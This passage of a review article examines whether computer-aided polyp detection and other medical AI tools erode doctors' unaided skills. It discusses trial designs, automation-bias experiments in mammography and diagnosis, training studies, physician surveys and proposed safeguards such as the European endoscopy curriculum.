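### Comparisons with doctors who had not used AI

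If weakened comparison groups explain much of the gain from AI, the gain should be smaller when researchers compare AI-assisted examinations with unaided ones from before AI arrived. The available studies do not show a consistent pattern.

| Study | Unaided comparison | ADR without AI | ADR with AI | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Same months | 22.4% | 25.3% | +2.9 |
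| Misawa and colleagues | Same years | 32.4% | 40.5% | +8.1 |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Before AI | 28.4% | 25.3% | −3.1 |
| Zhang, Gong and colleagues | Before AI | 27.3% | 29.5% | +2.2 |
| Rural US hospital | Before AI | 30.1% | 35.8% | +5.7 |
| Austrian hospital | Before AI | 32.3% | 41.0% | +8.7 |

The rural figures come from *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection*, which covers three doctors, none of them a gastroenterologist. All three had a higher ADR with AI than before it, but the rise was statistically significant for only one.

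In Austria, Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the problem that the Polish group describes. For *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate*, they took their unaided colonoscopies from random months in 2017 and 2018 so that staff experience with CADe would not affect the comparison. The adenoma detection rate was still 8.7 points higher with AI. But 15.2% of the patients examined with AI had come to have a known polyp removed, compared with 6.5% of the earlier patients, and doctors usually find an adenoma in such patients. Doctors also found advanced adenomas in 16.8% of patients with AI and 7.9% without it, a much larger difference than in randomised trials of AI. Much of the Austrian gain was therefore probably due to differences between the two groups of patients.

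The inexperienced Norwegian doctors also found more polyps with AI than they had before using it, though practice may have helped. These comparisons make it unlikely that a decline in doctors' unaided skills explains all of AI's apparent benefit, but they are too inconsistent to show whether it explains part of it.

### Trials that randomise hospitals

Researchers can avoid the problem by randomising hospitals or doctors instead of patients, so that the comparison doctors never use AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study close to this design, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the Veterans Health Administration, the US public health system for military veterans. The study compared 269 endoscopists at 42 randomly selected facilities that had received GI Genius with 547 endoscopists at 97 control facilities. AI significantly raised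 ADR at every skill level.

Weakened skills cannot explain that result unless many doctors at the control facilities had used AI elsewhere. It is the best evidence against the idea that the gain in trials comes entirely from the comparison group performing worse. It does not test whether the doctors with AI became worse without it, which could happen even if AI raises detection while in use.

To measure both effects, researchers could assign some clinics to work without AI and others, over the same months, to alternate by date between using AI and working without it, as the Polish clinics did. Comparing aided and unaided days at the alternating clinics would give the gap that a conventional trial reports. Comparing their unaided days with the clinics without AI would show how much of that gap comes from doctors' weakened skills. A change in season or national screening policy should affect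 both sets of clinics, so it would not be mistaken for deskilling.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, which could also work. Half the doctors would start without AI and then use it, while the other half would do the reverse. In the first period, the unaided doctors have never used AI, so the gap between the groups measures what AI adds. In the second, the unaided doctors have just stopped using it. If AI adds two points and exposure to it lowers unaided performance by six, the gap would be two points in the first period and eight in the second. This design would detect a loss that persists after AI is withdrawn, but it could miss one that appears only while doctors alternate between working with and without it.

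Most existing trials cannot settle the argument as published, because they do not separate comparison doctors who had already used AI from those who had not. Zhou likewise argues that the Polish explanation is hard to support without this information. ACCEPT has the same problem because it alternates AI by date at the same clinics. If the Polish group is right, ACCEPT will overstate how much AI improves detection.

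The teams behind completed trials could look for this effect in their own records. If alternating between AI-assisted and unaided colonoscopies weakens doctors' skills, ADR in the unaided group should fall as the trial goes on and end up below the same doctors' ADR from before the trial. The comparison with pre-trial ADR needs caution. Puig and Pellisé suggest that doctors are more careful with every patient when they know they are in a trial, which could hide a loss of skill until the trial ends.

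## Controlled experiments on attention, reliance and learning

Clinical records can suggest that doctors find less without AI after they have worked with it, but they rarely show why. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Doctors may search a smaller part of the image, pay less attention because they expect the AI to catch what they miss, or get less practice at spotting growths themselves. Trainees may never learn to spot them well. Experiments give some support to each explanation, but most tested people while the AI was on or within minutes of its removal, and in several the participants were not doctors.

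This subject has more theory than measurement. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) distinguish deskilling, which they attribute mainly to reduced practice, from "upskilling inhibition", which other writers call never-skilling. The 22 articles in their systematic review are interview studies, reviews, essays and opinion pieces. They are a good guide to what doctors and scholars worry about, but do not measure skill before and after AI.

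### A narrower search

An endoscopist who is used to the AI's boxes may move her eyes around the screen less. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, tested this with 21 people, 11 experienced in endoscopy and 10 novices. Each watched the same 29 colonoscopy videos twice, three weeks apart, once with boxes from GI Genius (the system the Norwegian doctors used) and once without. Seventeen videos showed one polyp each, and the other 12 showed none, but the software had drawn false boxes in them. Participants pressed a button when they saw a polyp, while glasses tracked their eyes.

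With the boxes on, the median distance participants' eyes travelled fell from 249 to 233 cm, or about 6.5%. In the videos without polyps, it fell from 369 to 330 cm, or about 11%. Troya and colleagues read this as reduced effort, presumably because people were waiting for a box to appear. But participants' eyes may instead have travelled less because the boxes held their attention. Every video without a polyp contained at least one false box, and participants looked at these boxes for about 44% of the time the boxes were on screen. Showing participants videos in which the software runs but draws no boxes would distinguish between the two explanations.

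Despite their shorter eye movements, participants found as many polyps with the boxes as without them, a median of 16 out of 17. This is limited reassurance, because most of these polyps were easy to find, and a narrow search should do the most harm when the software fails to mark a polyp. Participants also mistook normal lining for a polyp more often with the boxes, in a median of six cases compared with four without.

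Everyone watched the same videos, so differences between patients could not distort the comparison, as they may have in the Polish study. But the camera's path was also fixed, so the experiment cannot show whether doctors look behind fewer folds when they have AI.

The Japanese EYE-SIGHT trial gives better evidence that it matters how widely doctors look across the screen. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* reports that researchers randomised 400 patients at four hospitals to an ordinary colonoscopy or one in which an eye tracker guided the doctor. The tracker gave a high tone when the doctor looked at the outer part of the screen and a low tone when she did not. Guided doctors spent 33.7% of their viewing on the outer part, compared with 25.8% for unguided doctors, and found adenomas in 53.3% of patients, compared with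 39.2%. They took only slightly longer (8.4 minutes against 8). Only doctors who had initially spent little of their viewing on the outer part improved.

With about 200 patients in each group, the true gain could be from about 4 to 24 percentage points. The doctors also knew when they were receiving guidance, and a tone that responded to their every glance may have made them more alert in general. The trial still makes it plausible that a modest change in where doctors look could change ADR by as much as it fell in Poland. The trial found no difference in advanced adenomas, and their count also stayed level in Poland.

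Evidence is still lacking on whether CADe draws doctors' eyes away from the edges of the screen. Troya and colleagues measured how far participants' eyes travelled, but mapped where they looked for only two participants watching one video. Radboud University Medical Center's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection*, a registry entry for a completed study, describes tracking endoscopists' eyes during live colonoscopies with CADe in 52 patients. This setting is more realistic than watching a video because the doctor steers the camera.

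Even clear evidence that doctors search more narrowly while the AI's boxes are on screen would not be enough to show deskilling, because they may search widely again as soon as the boxes are gone.

### Less vigilance when help is coming

Breast screening had computer-aided detection long before colonoscopy. In the older systems, a reader searched the mammogram unaided, then looked again with the computer's prompts displayed. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, asked whether people search less thoroughly the first time when they know prompts will follow.

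In one experiment, 52 non-experts each searched 100 computer-generated images for clusters of tiny bright specks, which can indicate cancer in a real mammogram. Everyone did the task both with and without prompts. When participants expected prompts, they looked at less of the image before the prompts appeared. The difference was about 0.8 standard deviations of the change between conditions, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

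Participants found many more of the targets that the computer marked. They searched less of the image, but their performance on unmarked targets did not differ significantly between the two conditions. However, with 52 people, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller loss.

This is the best-known experiment on the "safety net" idea, but it does not fit deskilling as well as it first appears to. The same people looked at more of the image when they knew that no prompts would follow, so they were adjusting their effort to the help they expected. The Polish doctors knew which days were without AI, so on this evidence alone they should have searched fully on those days. For them to find less, searching less would have had to become a habit, and Du-Crow and colleagues did not test for that.

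Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, later compared different ways of showing the prompts. People missed fewer targets overall, without raising more false alarms, when they searched first and saw the prompts afterwards than when the prompts appeared together with the image. Colonoscopy software uses the less favourable method, drawing its boxes while the doctor is still searching.

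Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, ran a similar test with 10 professional readers from the British breast screening programme, tracking their eyes as they read. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 with AI six weeks later. Forty of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI had missed 14 of these. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six.

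Most of the loss probably came from how the readers judged what they saw, rather than from looking less. The cancers they caught on these mammograms fell by almost half, while the number of times per second that their eyes came to rest on a spot fell only about 6%, from 0.47 to 0.44. They also raised fewer false alarms on 14 normal mammograms where the AI had wrongly marked something, correctly passing 39% as normal, up from 21%. Demanding stronger evidence before calling a woman back would explain both the missed cancers and the drop in false alarms.

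The scores on the AI's prompts may have contributed, perhaps because low scores led readers to dismiss their own suspicions. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI had placed three marks, scored at 35, 35 and 10 out of 100 for suspicion. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI.

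The eye movements give little support to the idea that readers became less vigilant overall. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Taib and colleagues state that correct AI suggestions did not change readers' eye movements. If readers had become less watchful overall, they should have looked less at every mammogram. It seems more likely that the readers took the absence of a mark as reassurance about that particular image.

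The experiment was limited by having only ten readers and because the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the set. All the readers used AI in the second round, so any other change between the rounds would look like an effect of AI. Although letting the AI guide attention hurts when the software has missed something, it can help when the software is right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, and were more accurate with AI than without it. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* attributes this partly to the radiologists spending more of their attention on suspicious areas.

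### Following wrong advice

Doctors can also make mistakes by accepting incorrect AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in an experiment that Sánchez describes. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

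| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell by more than 33 percentage points. The system was simulated, nearly one in three of its suggestions was wrong, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that radiologists can be swayed by bad advice, but not how often this happens at work.

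Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can mislead doctors in the same way. In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received the model's unaltered suggestions. For the other, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the model, and the group given faulty suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

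Since about three in ten participants did not consult the model, the difference between the groups is probably smaller than the effect on those who did. However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group working without AI, so some of the difference may come from good advice raising one group's scores.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally under both labels. This suggests that the problem lies in how people use advice when they are unsure, rather than in a particular tendency to trust machines.

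When the AI makes few errors, the damage is small. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. After they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy improved more often than it fell. It fell in 32 observations (0.6%), and they adopted an AI error in only 12 of those (0.2% of the total).

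That 0.2% can't be compared directly with the mammography figures, because it is a share of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong in 2% of observations, for example, the pathologists would have adopted one in ten of its errors. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs the share of all observations, since it reflects how many patients are affected, while a researcher studying how strongly doctors defer to AI needs the share of the AI's errors that doctors adopt.

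All these experiments are about automation bias, and none of them shows a loss of skill. Taib's readers had caught 71% of the same cancers six weeks earlier, and nothing in the experiment suggests they could no longer do so without AI. Deferring to the software could still lead to deskilling if doctors stop using their own judgement, but the researchers would have needed a third round without AI to find that out.

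### Performance once the tool is gone

A study led by Grace Liu of Carnegie Mellon University did include such a test, though not with doctors. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people through an online research platform for three randomised experiments and analysed the results of 1,058. Participants solved fraction problems in the first two experiments and, in the third, answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test.

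About half the participants had an AI assistant beside the problems. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution in advance, so participants could get the right answer by typing a one-word request. After five to 12 problems, depending on the experiment, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on the same three final problems alone. A session took about 13 to 15 minutes. Participants could skip problems, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

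The AI group did better while it had the assistant and worse on the final problems. In the table, wrong answers are the total minus the problems that participants solved or skipped.

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | AI earlier (185 people) | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| 1. Fractions | No AI (120) | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| 2. Fractions | AI earlier (308) | 71% | 10% | 19% |
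| 2. Fractions | No AI (277) | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| 3. Reading | AI earlier (85) | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| 3. Reading | No AI (83) | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is not reliable. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass by copying answers. As a result, they excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it. If the AI group contained the same share of people who struggle with fractions, and those people solved none of the final problems, the exclusions alone would produce a gap of about 18 points. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the whole gap could have appeared without any harm from AI.

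The researchers corrected this problem in the second experiment by testing everyone on three easy fractions before the AI appeared. They then excluded similar shares of both groups, and the gap shrank to about six points, with a plausible range from one to 12. This is the most reliable estimate for fractions. The difference in skipping was statistically significant in the first and third experiments, but not in the second.

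Liu and colleagues put much of their emphasis on persistence, as people who had used AI gave up sooner. But skipping explains at most about half of the gap in problems solved in each experiment. In the second, for example, the AI group solved six percentage points fewer problems and skipped three points more. Even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, a gap of three points would remain from problems they tried and got wrong, perhaps because they were less practised or tried less hard.

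Practice is an obvious possible explanation. The people without AI had just worked through a series of similar problems by themselves, while many in the AI group had been reading off answers. The AI group may have lost no skill and simply missed a warm-up. The distinction matters for a doctor's patients because the effect of a missed warm-up should disappear after a few unaided examinations, but the effect of a lost skill would not.

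How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who reported using it mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% solved by people who had no AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so these groups may have differed from the start. The 37 people who said they had not used it solved 89%, well above the group without AI, although both had worked unaided. They must have been more able or more motivated to begin with, and the three easy questions at the start did not detect this. The same kind of difference could explain part of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

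It is hard to say which of these groups an endoscopist resembles. For the task that ADR measures, noticing that there is something to look at, CADe's box is the answer, although it is only a hint in the sense that she must still decide what to do about the growth. The box also tends to appear before she would have reacted on her own. In Troya's experiment, the software marked a polyp after a median of 1.16 seconds, while people working without it needed 2.97 seconds to press the button. An endoscopist who uses CADe therefore gets less practice at noticing polyps unprompted, even though she examines as many patients as before. However, participants in that experiment reacted no faster with the boxes than without them, which suggests that they were still checking the lining themselves.

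Liu's trial is good evidence that brief AI help can lower unaided performance in general reasoning, but it did not test a visual skill that a doctor has practised thousands of times. Its participants were members of the public doing arithmetic and reading for a few dollars, with nothing at stake if they gave up, whereas an endoscopist has years of training and a patient in front of her.

### Learning with AI

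Missed practice matters most for trainees. Earlier research found that endoscopists who detect more polyps tend to look along the sides and bottom of the screen, in a U shape. Troya and colleagues are concerned that a trainee who follows the AI's boxes from the start might never develop that habit.

Outside medicine, several randomised trials support the general worry that using AI can weaken people's skills. Lenharo describes one by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which secondary school students practised mathematics with the language model GPT-4 and then did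 worse without it. A version built to tutor them did less harm, so the harm depended on how the AI was designed.

The medical evidence is more favourable, partly because it often concerns AI used for teaching. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised study in which 12 radiology residents (doctors training as specialists) learned to grade breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored an average of 52 afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert in person and 38 for those who studied alone. With 12 residents in three groups, each average depends on only a few people. The comparison also favours AI more than daily work would, because the residents who studied alone had no teacher, and almost any feedback would probably have helped them. A trainee in a clinic with CADe already has a supervisor, so the software adds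 less and may replace some of the effort that helps her learn.

A larger trial, *Effectiveness of traditional, artificial intelligence-assisted, and virtual reality training modalities*, had less favourable results for AI. It randomised people learning basic heart ultrasound to traditional teaching, AI-assisted teaching or virtual reality. On a 25-point scale for image quality, the traditional group averaged 15.8 and the AI group 13.4. The AI group still met the trial's standard for "non-inferior", which the researchers had set in advance as a deficit of less than five points.

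The trial's five-point non-inferiority margin is generous on a 25-point scale. The published limit implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 3.8 points for the AI group's deficit. The AI group was therefore non-inferior by the trial's definition, but clearly worse than the group with traditional teaching.

Three months later, the researchers tested 64 of the participants again. The traditional group averaged 14.9 and the AI group 13.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group's average had barely changed, while the traditional group's had fallen by 0.9 points. So there was no sign that people who learn with AI forget faster, although they may have learned less to begin with. The result is relevant to never-skilling only to the extent that participants did the test scans without the AI's guidance.

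*Learning curve analysis of artificial intelligence-assisted ultrasound*, a pilot study of trainee anaesthetists learning to find a nerve with ultrasound, found no significant difference in success rates between AI-assisted and conventional training. The study was too small to rule out a benefit or a harm. The trainees who used AI reported more confidence. If they are not also more skilled, that confidence could make them less likely to ask for help when the software is unavailable.

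The most direct evidence on colonoscopy is still the small comparison by Orzeszko and colleagues, in which doctors who had trained with CADe later found more adenomas when working without it. This is evidence against severe never-skilling. The lack of a clear change among the inexperienced Norwegian doctors is weaker evidence against it.

Differences in what the AI did during practice help reconcile the trials from inside and outside medicine. In the coding and mathematics trials, it could complete the task for the learner. In the ultrasound training, it helped people with a task they still had to do by hand, or gave them feedback on their judgement. CADe lies between the two. The trainee must still steer the camera, clean the lining and look behind the folds, and she will learn those skills much as before. If she fails to learn one skill, it is most likely to be recognising a small, flat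 adenoma that has not been pointed out to her.

### From fifteen minutes to several years

Short experiments can isolate the effect of AI better than the clinical records can. Researchers randomly assign who uses AI and give everyone the same images or problems, so a change in patients or a suspended screening programme cannot explain the result. If people do worse after using AI in a well-run experiment, AI is very probably the reason.

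These experiments are much weaker evidence about how long the effect lasts. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the assistant away, and say they do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days. In Poland, the AI was on or off for whole days, so a doctor working without it had usually had at least a night's rest since last using it. An effect that fades within an hour therefore could not explain the Polish results, but one that lasts a day or two could, and would also fit the Norwegian result.

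Repeated use of AI could strengthen or weaken the effect. Each day with AI might make unaided work feel more tiresome, as Liu and colleagues suspect, so that a small drop in effort grows over the years. Or doctors who switch back and forth might learn to concentrate harder on days without AI, much as Du-Crow's participants looked at more of the image when no prompts were coming. A 15-minute session can't show which is more likely, and its numbers don't carry over to the clinic. The six-point gap in Liu's second experiment matches the six-point fall in Poland only by coincidence, since one is a share of fraction problems and the other a share of patients.

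Fifteen minutes is also far too short for a skill to fade through lack of practice, so something quicker must have lowered the scores in Liu's trial, such as less effort or the missed warm-up. The experiments are therefore most useful for assessing the fast explanations for a fall as quick as the Polish one, and provide almost no evidence about slow decline in doctors who use CADe for a decade.

The closest parallel to slow decline comes from accounting. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki, and his colleagues. The accountants they studied had relied on an automated system (without AI) for more than ten years, and when it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The software did those tasks in full, whereas an endoscopist with CADe still inspects every stretch of bowel herself and sees every polyp she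 removes. If she loses the ability to notice polyps unprompted, she should lose it more slowly than the accountants lost their skills, and a study lasting a few months would probably miss the decline.

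## What doctors fear and what medicine is doing about it

Most US doctors say they worry that AI will erode clinical skills, though they are far more concerned about trainees than about themselves. They disagree about how much that loss would matter. Hospitals and professional bodies have proposed safeguards and adopted a few, but no trial has yet shown that any of them preserves doctors' skill at working without AI. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo in June 2026 that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

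### What the surveys asked

The most widely quoted figures on concern about deskilling, 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses, come from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the US through online panels between 11 and 14 March 2026, asking "How concerned are you about deskilling?" The published chart gives one percentage for each group, without the answer options. For a question about advertising, the report combined "somewhat concerned" and "very concerned", so the 77% may include many doctors who are only mildly concerned. With samples this small, the gap between doctors and nurses could be due to chance.

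The question was not about doctors' own skills, but Lenharo wrote that 77% of physicians were worried about losing "their skills", and a week later ThePrint's *77% of doctors scared of losing their skills due to AI* (2026) described them as scared rather than worried. In its June press release, Wolters Kluwer described deskilling as a growing overreliance on AI that weakens clinicians' skills and their ability to spot its mistakes. That definition mixes deskilling with automation bias. The survey also focused on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Doctors mostly used it for tasks such as summarising research, so the survey reveals little about what endoscopists think of CADe.

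Wolters Kluwer has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells UpToDate, a medical reference service, which it names in its report as a trusted place to check AI's answers. In January 2026, on a page that also promoted UpToDate, Wolters Kluwer quoted its chief medical officer on the "emerging risk of clinical deskilling". The percentages may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to prefer a survey with more precise questions.

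The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and early February of that year, and 1,163 of them answered a question about whose skills AI might erode.

| Whose skills | Physicians answering 4 or 5, where 5 is "very concerned" |
|---|---|
| Current medical students and residents | 70% |
| Colleagues | 40% |
| Their own | 28% |

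The 28% figure is the closest to what the headlines described. It was higher among physicians with less than ten years in practice (35%) than among those with more than 30 years (21%). The gap between doctors' worry about colleagues and their worry about themselves may mean that they underestimate their own risk. But a doctor can also worry about a few careless colleagues without thinking that most doctors, herself included, are in danger. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of the physicians in a November survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, used AI daily, and that physicians worried about its possible effect on trainees.

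These figures are not evidence that anyone has lost a skill, because doctors are poorly placed to notice such a loss. In the Polish study, the average endoscopist did 34 unaided colonoscopies after AI was introduced. She would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients at the old detection rate and about eight at the new one. No doctor could notice that difference, so one who reports no concern could have lost as much skill as one who is alarmed. Respondents to the Wolters Kluwer survey may also have been reacting to the Polish study, which had made international news seven months earlier, so an article that cites both, as Lenharo's does, may be counting the same evidence twice.

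### Calculators, keyhole surgery and autopilot

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks the big question about deskilling is "So what?" He gives the example of the stethoscope in Rosenbluth's 2025 New York Times article, *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* Doctors in the 1700s examined the heart and lungs without one, and many doctors today would struggle to. Wachter told AAMCNews that he can no longer read a map, "and that's fine". Nabil Chehade uses keyhole surgery to make a similar argument, and van de Sande and colleagues compare well-managed reliance on AI to using calculators and autopilot.

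Christine Nellemann, the chair of Denmark's Council on Ethics, uses the calculator to argue the opposite. In a November 2026 warning reported by Christensen, she says that calculators and mobile phones made people worse at mental arithmetic and remembering phone numbers, and that AI is now having a similar effect. She wants doctors to know their profession well enough to take over when the technology fails. Her warning included no new data, and Christensen mentions no specific rule that the council wants hospitals to adopt.

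Both sides are right about calculators. People did get worse at arithmetic, but this did little harm because a calculator is nearly always at hand and almost never wrong. CADe meets neither condition, since some hospitals lack it and it misses some growths.

The stethoscope is a weaker comparison because the doctor must still interpret the sound, so she practises listening every time she uses it. CADe's box marks a possible polyp, which she would otherwise have practised spotting herself.

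In keyhole surgery, surgeons replaced one manual skill with another, which by Chehade's account they could eventually use to handle many of the complications too. When CADe fails to mark a polyp, it gives the endoscopist no new way to find it, so she has to rely on the very skill that is supposed to be safe to lose. Chehade was also speaking from memory at a conference, and he gave no figures on patients who needed open surgery in the meantime.

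Autopilot is the closest parallel, since a person remains responsible and has to take over when it fails. Replying to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues cite research in which heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual flying. According to Wachter, airline pilots must pass simulator tests every six months to show that they have kept those skills. Davenport (2025), in *Deskilling Healthcare*, thinks the problem is probably greater among private pilots, who lack such a programme. The analogy therefore supports regular testing rather than letting the skill go. Medicine's problem is also harder in one respect, because an autopilot normally sounds an alarm when it disconnects, while CADe gives no signal when it misses a flat adenoma.

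The two camps are closer than their analogies suggest. Wachter himself warns that deskilling could endanger patients during the current transition, when a doctor used to AI may move to a hospital without it. He also argues that rejecting AI would leave patients with health care that already serves them badly. Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, asked Tanner's conference audience the more useful question of which skills doctors need to retain.

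### Outages, missed lesions and the duty to catch errors

Software faults and network outages can make a tool unavailable when doctors need it, as Physicians Practice (2026) points out, and those who rely on it too heavily may be unprepared. For colonoscopy, how much this matters depends on how often doctors work without AI. Suppose a clinic does 1,000 colonoscopies a year, its CADe fails during 2% of them, and the doctors' unaided ADR has dropped by six percentage points. They would miss adenomas in about one extra patient a year. A doctor who moved to a hospital without CADe and did 500 colonoscopies a year would miss them in about 30 extra patients, unless her skill came back. Outages alone are therefore a weak reason to worry about polyp detection, and Wachter's example of the travelling doctor is a much stronger one.

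Errors made while the AI is running affect more patients. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College Hospital London who wrote an editorial alongside the Polish study, told Rosenbluth that algorithms need long-term human oversight because their performance changes as conditions change. Even a change in overhead lighting can make the results badly wrong. "If I lose the skills, how am I going to spot the errors?" he asked. Levartovsky and Kopylov add that current systems do not warn an endoscopist who has exposed too little of the lining or withdrawn the camera too quickly. The law may also leave doctors responsible for spotting the AI's errors. Physicians Practice, writing about US malpractice, doubts that a court would accept "AI told me so" as a defence.

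Sri Adusumalli, the chief health information officer at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, doubts that doctors can monitor AI. Becker's Health IT (2026) quotes him as saying that people are "terrible at vigilance of algorithms" and that relying on them as the main safeguard is not sustainable. The mammogram experiment by Taib and colleagues supports him, because readers caught far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed than they had when working alone, even though they had the skill to find them.

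Ahmad and Adusumalli can both be right. A doctor who cannot recognise a flat adenoma will not notice that the AI has missed one, and even a doctor who can recognise it may fail to look. Preserving doctors' unaided skill is worthwhile as long as the software misses growths, but hospitals also need ways of catching errors that don't depend on a doctor's vigilance.

### The European curriculum

The most formal response in endoscopy comes from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, whose *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2026) sets out six statements. Experts voted anonymously on the drafts, and each statement needed 80% agreement to pass.

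| Statement, in brief | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Doctors who use AI need basic competence in standard endoscopy | 93% |
| They need a basic understanding of AI | 90% |
| Educational programmes should include practice with approved systems | 99% |
| Doctors should know about biases such as automation bias | 93% |
| Training should teach them not to rely exclusively on AI | 97% |
| Clinics should monitor measures such as ADR before, during and after AI's introduction | 92% |

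Mori and colleagues based the statements on expert opinion because a lack of prospective studies kept them from formally grading the evidence, so the high agreement does not show that the measures work. They also acknowledge that there is no established way to eliminate the biases they describe. The experts voted in February 2025, six months before the Polish results came out, although the final text cites those results. Uri Kopylov, who led one of the curriculum's three working groups, also co-wrote the letter with Levartovsky, which describes the evidence for such guidelines as scarce.

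The sixth statement is the most relevant to deskilling. Mori and colleagues suggest that a clinic may consider withdrawing the AI if monitoring reveals unwanted effects. They add that measuring doctors' own ability fairly might require a period without the AI. They do not specify how large a fall in ability should prompt action or how many colonoscopies a clinic would need to detect one.

### Scheduled days without AI

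A clinic would run AI-off sessions by choosing the days in advance, switching the software off for every patient on those days, and recording what the doctors find. Van de Sande's group recommends practice without AI for working doctors, either on patients or in simulation. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend it for doctors in specialist training, along with formal tests of competence and teaching on serrated lesions.

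No study has compared doctors who regularly work without AI with doctors who use it all the time, and the existing evidence is mixed. Doctors at the Polish clinics in effect had sessions without AI, so if AI caused the decline there, regular unaided work did not prevent it. The Yokohama doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and showed no decline. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss, even though they had no days without AI during the AI phase.

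Unaided work may do little good without feedback. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma on an AI-off day never learns that it was there. In a simulation, the instructor knows where every polyp is and can show her what she missed. Chris Longhurst, chief clinical and innovation officer at UC San Diego Health, told Rosenbluth that the health system has invested in simulation training that could serve this purpose. Rosenbluth reports no results on whether this training preserves skill.

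Simulation also avoids the harm of switching AI off for real patients. If AI raises ADR from 30% to 36%, in line with the randomised trials, then switching it off for 100 of a clinic's 1,000 colonoscopies a year would leave adenomas undetected in about six patients. Outages at the same clinic might leave them undetected in one patient a year, so practice on patients needs a better justification than preparing for outages. The harm would probably be small, since most of the extra adenomas that AI finds are tiny. Not every guideline recommends using AI, either. According to *The utility of artificial intelligence in visualization of pediatric gastrointestinal mucosa*, the American Gastroenterological Association decided in April 2025 not to recommend for or against CADe, because its benefits and drawbacks were closely balanced.

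### Separate results with and without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit doctors' performance with and without AI separately, since a combined figure can hide a loss of unaided skill. Such an audit needs a baseline from before AI was introduced and continuing examinations without it, which a clinic that uses CADe for every patient does not perform.

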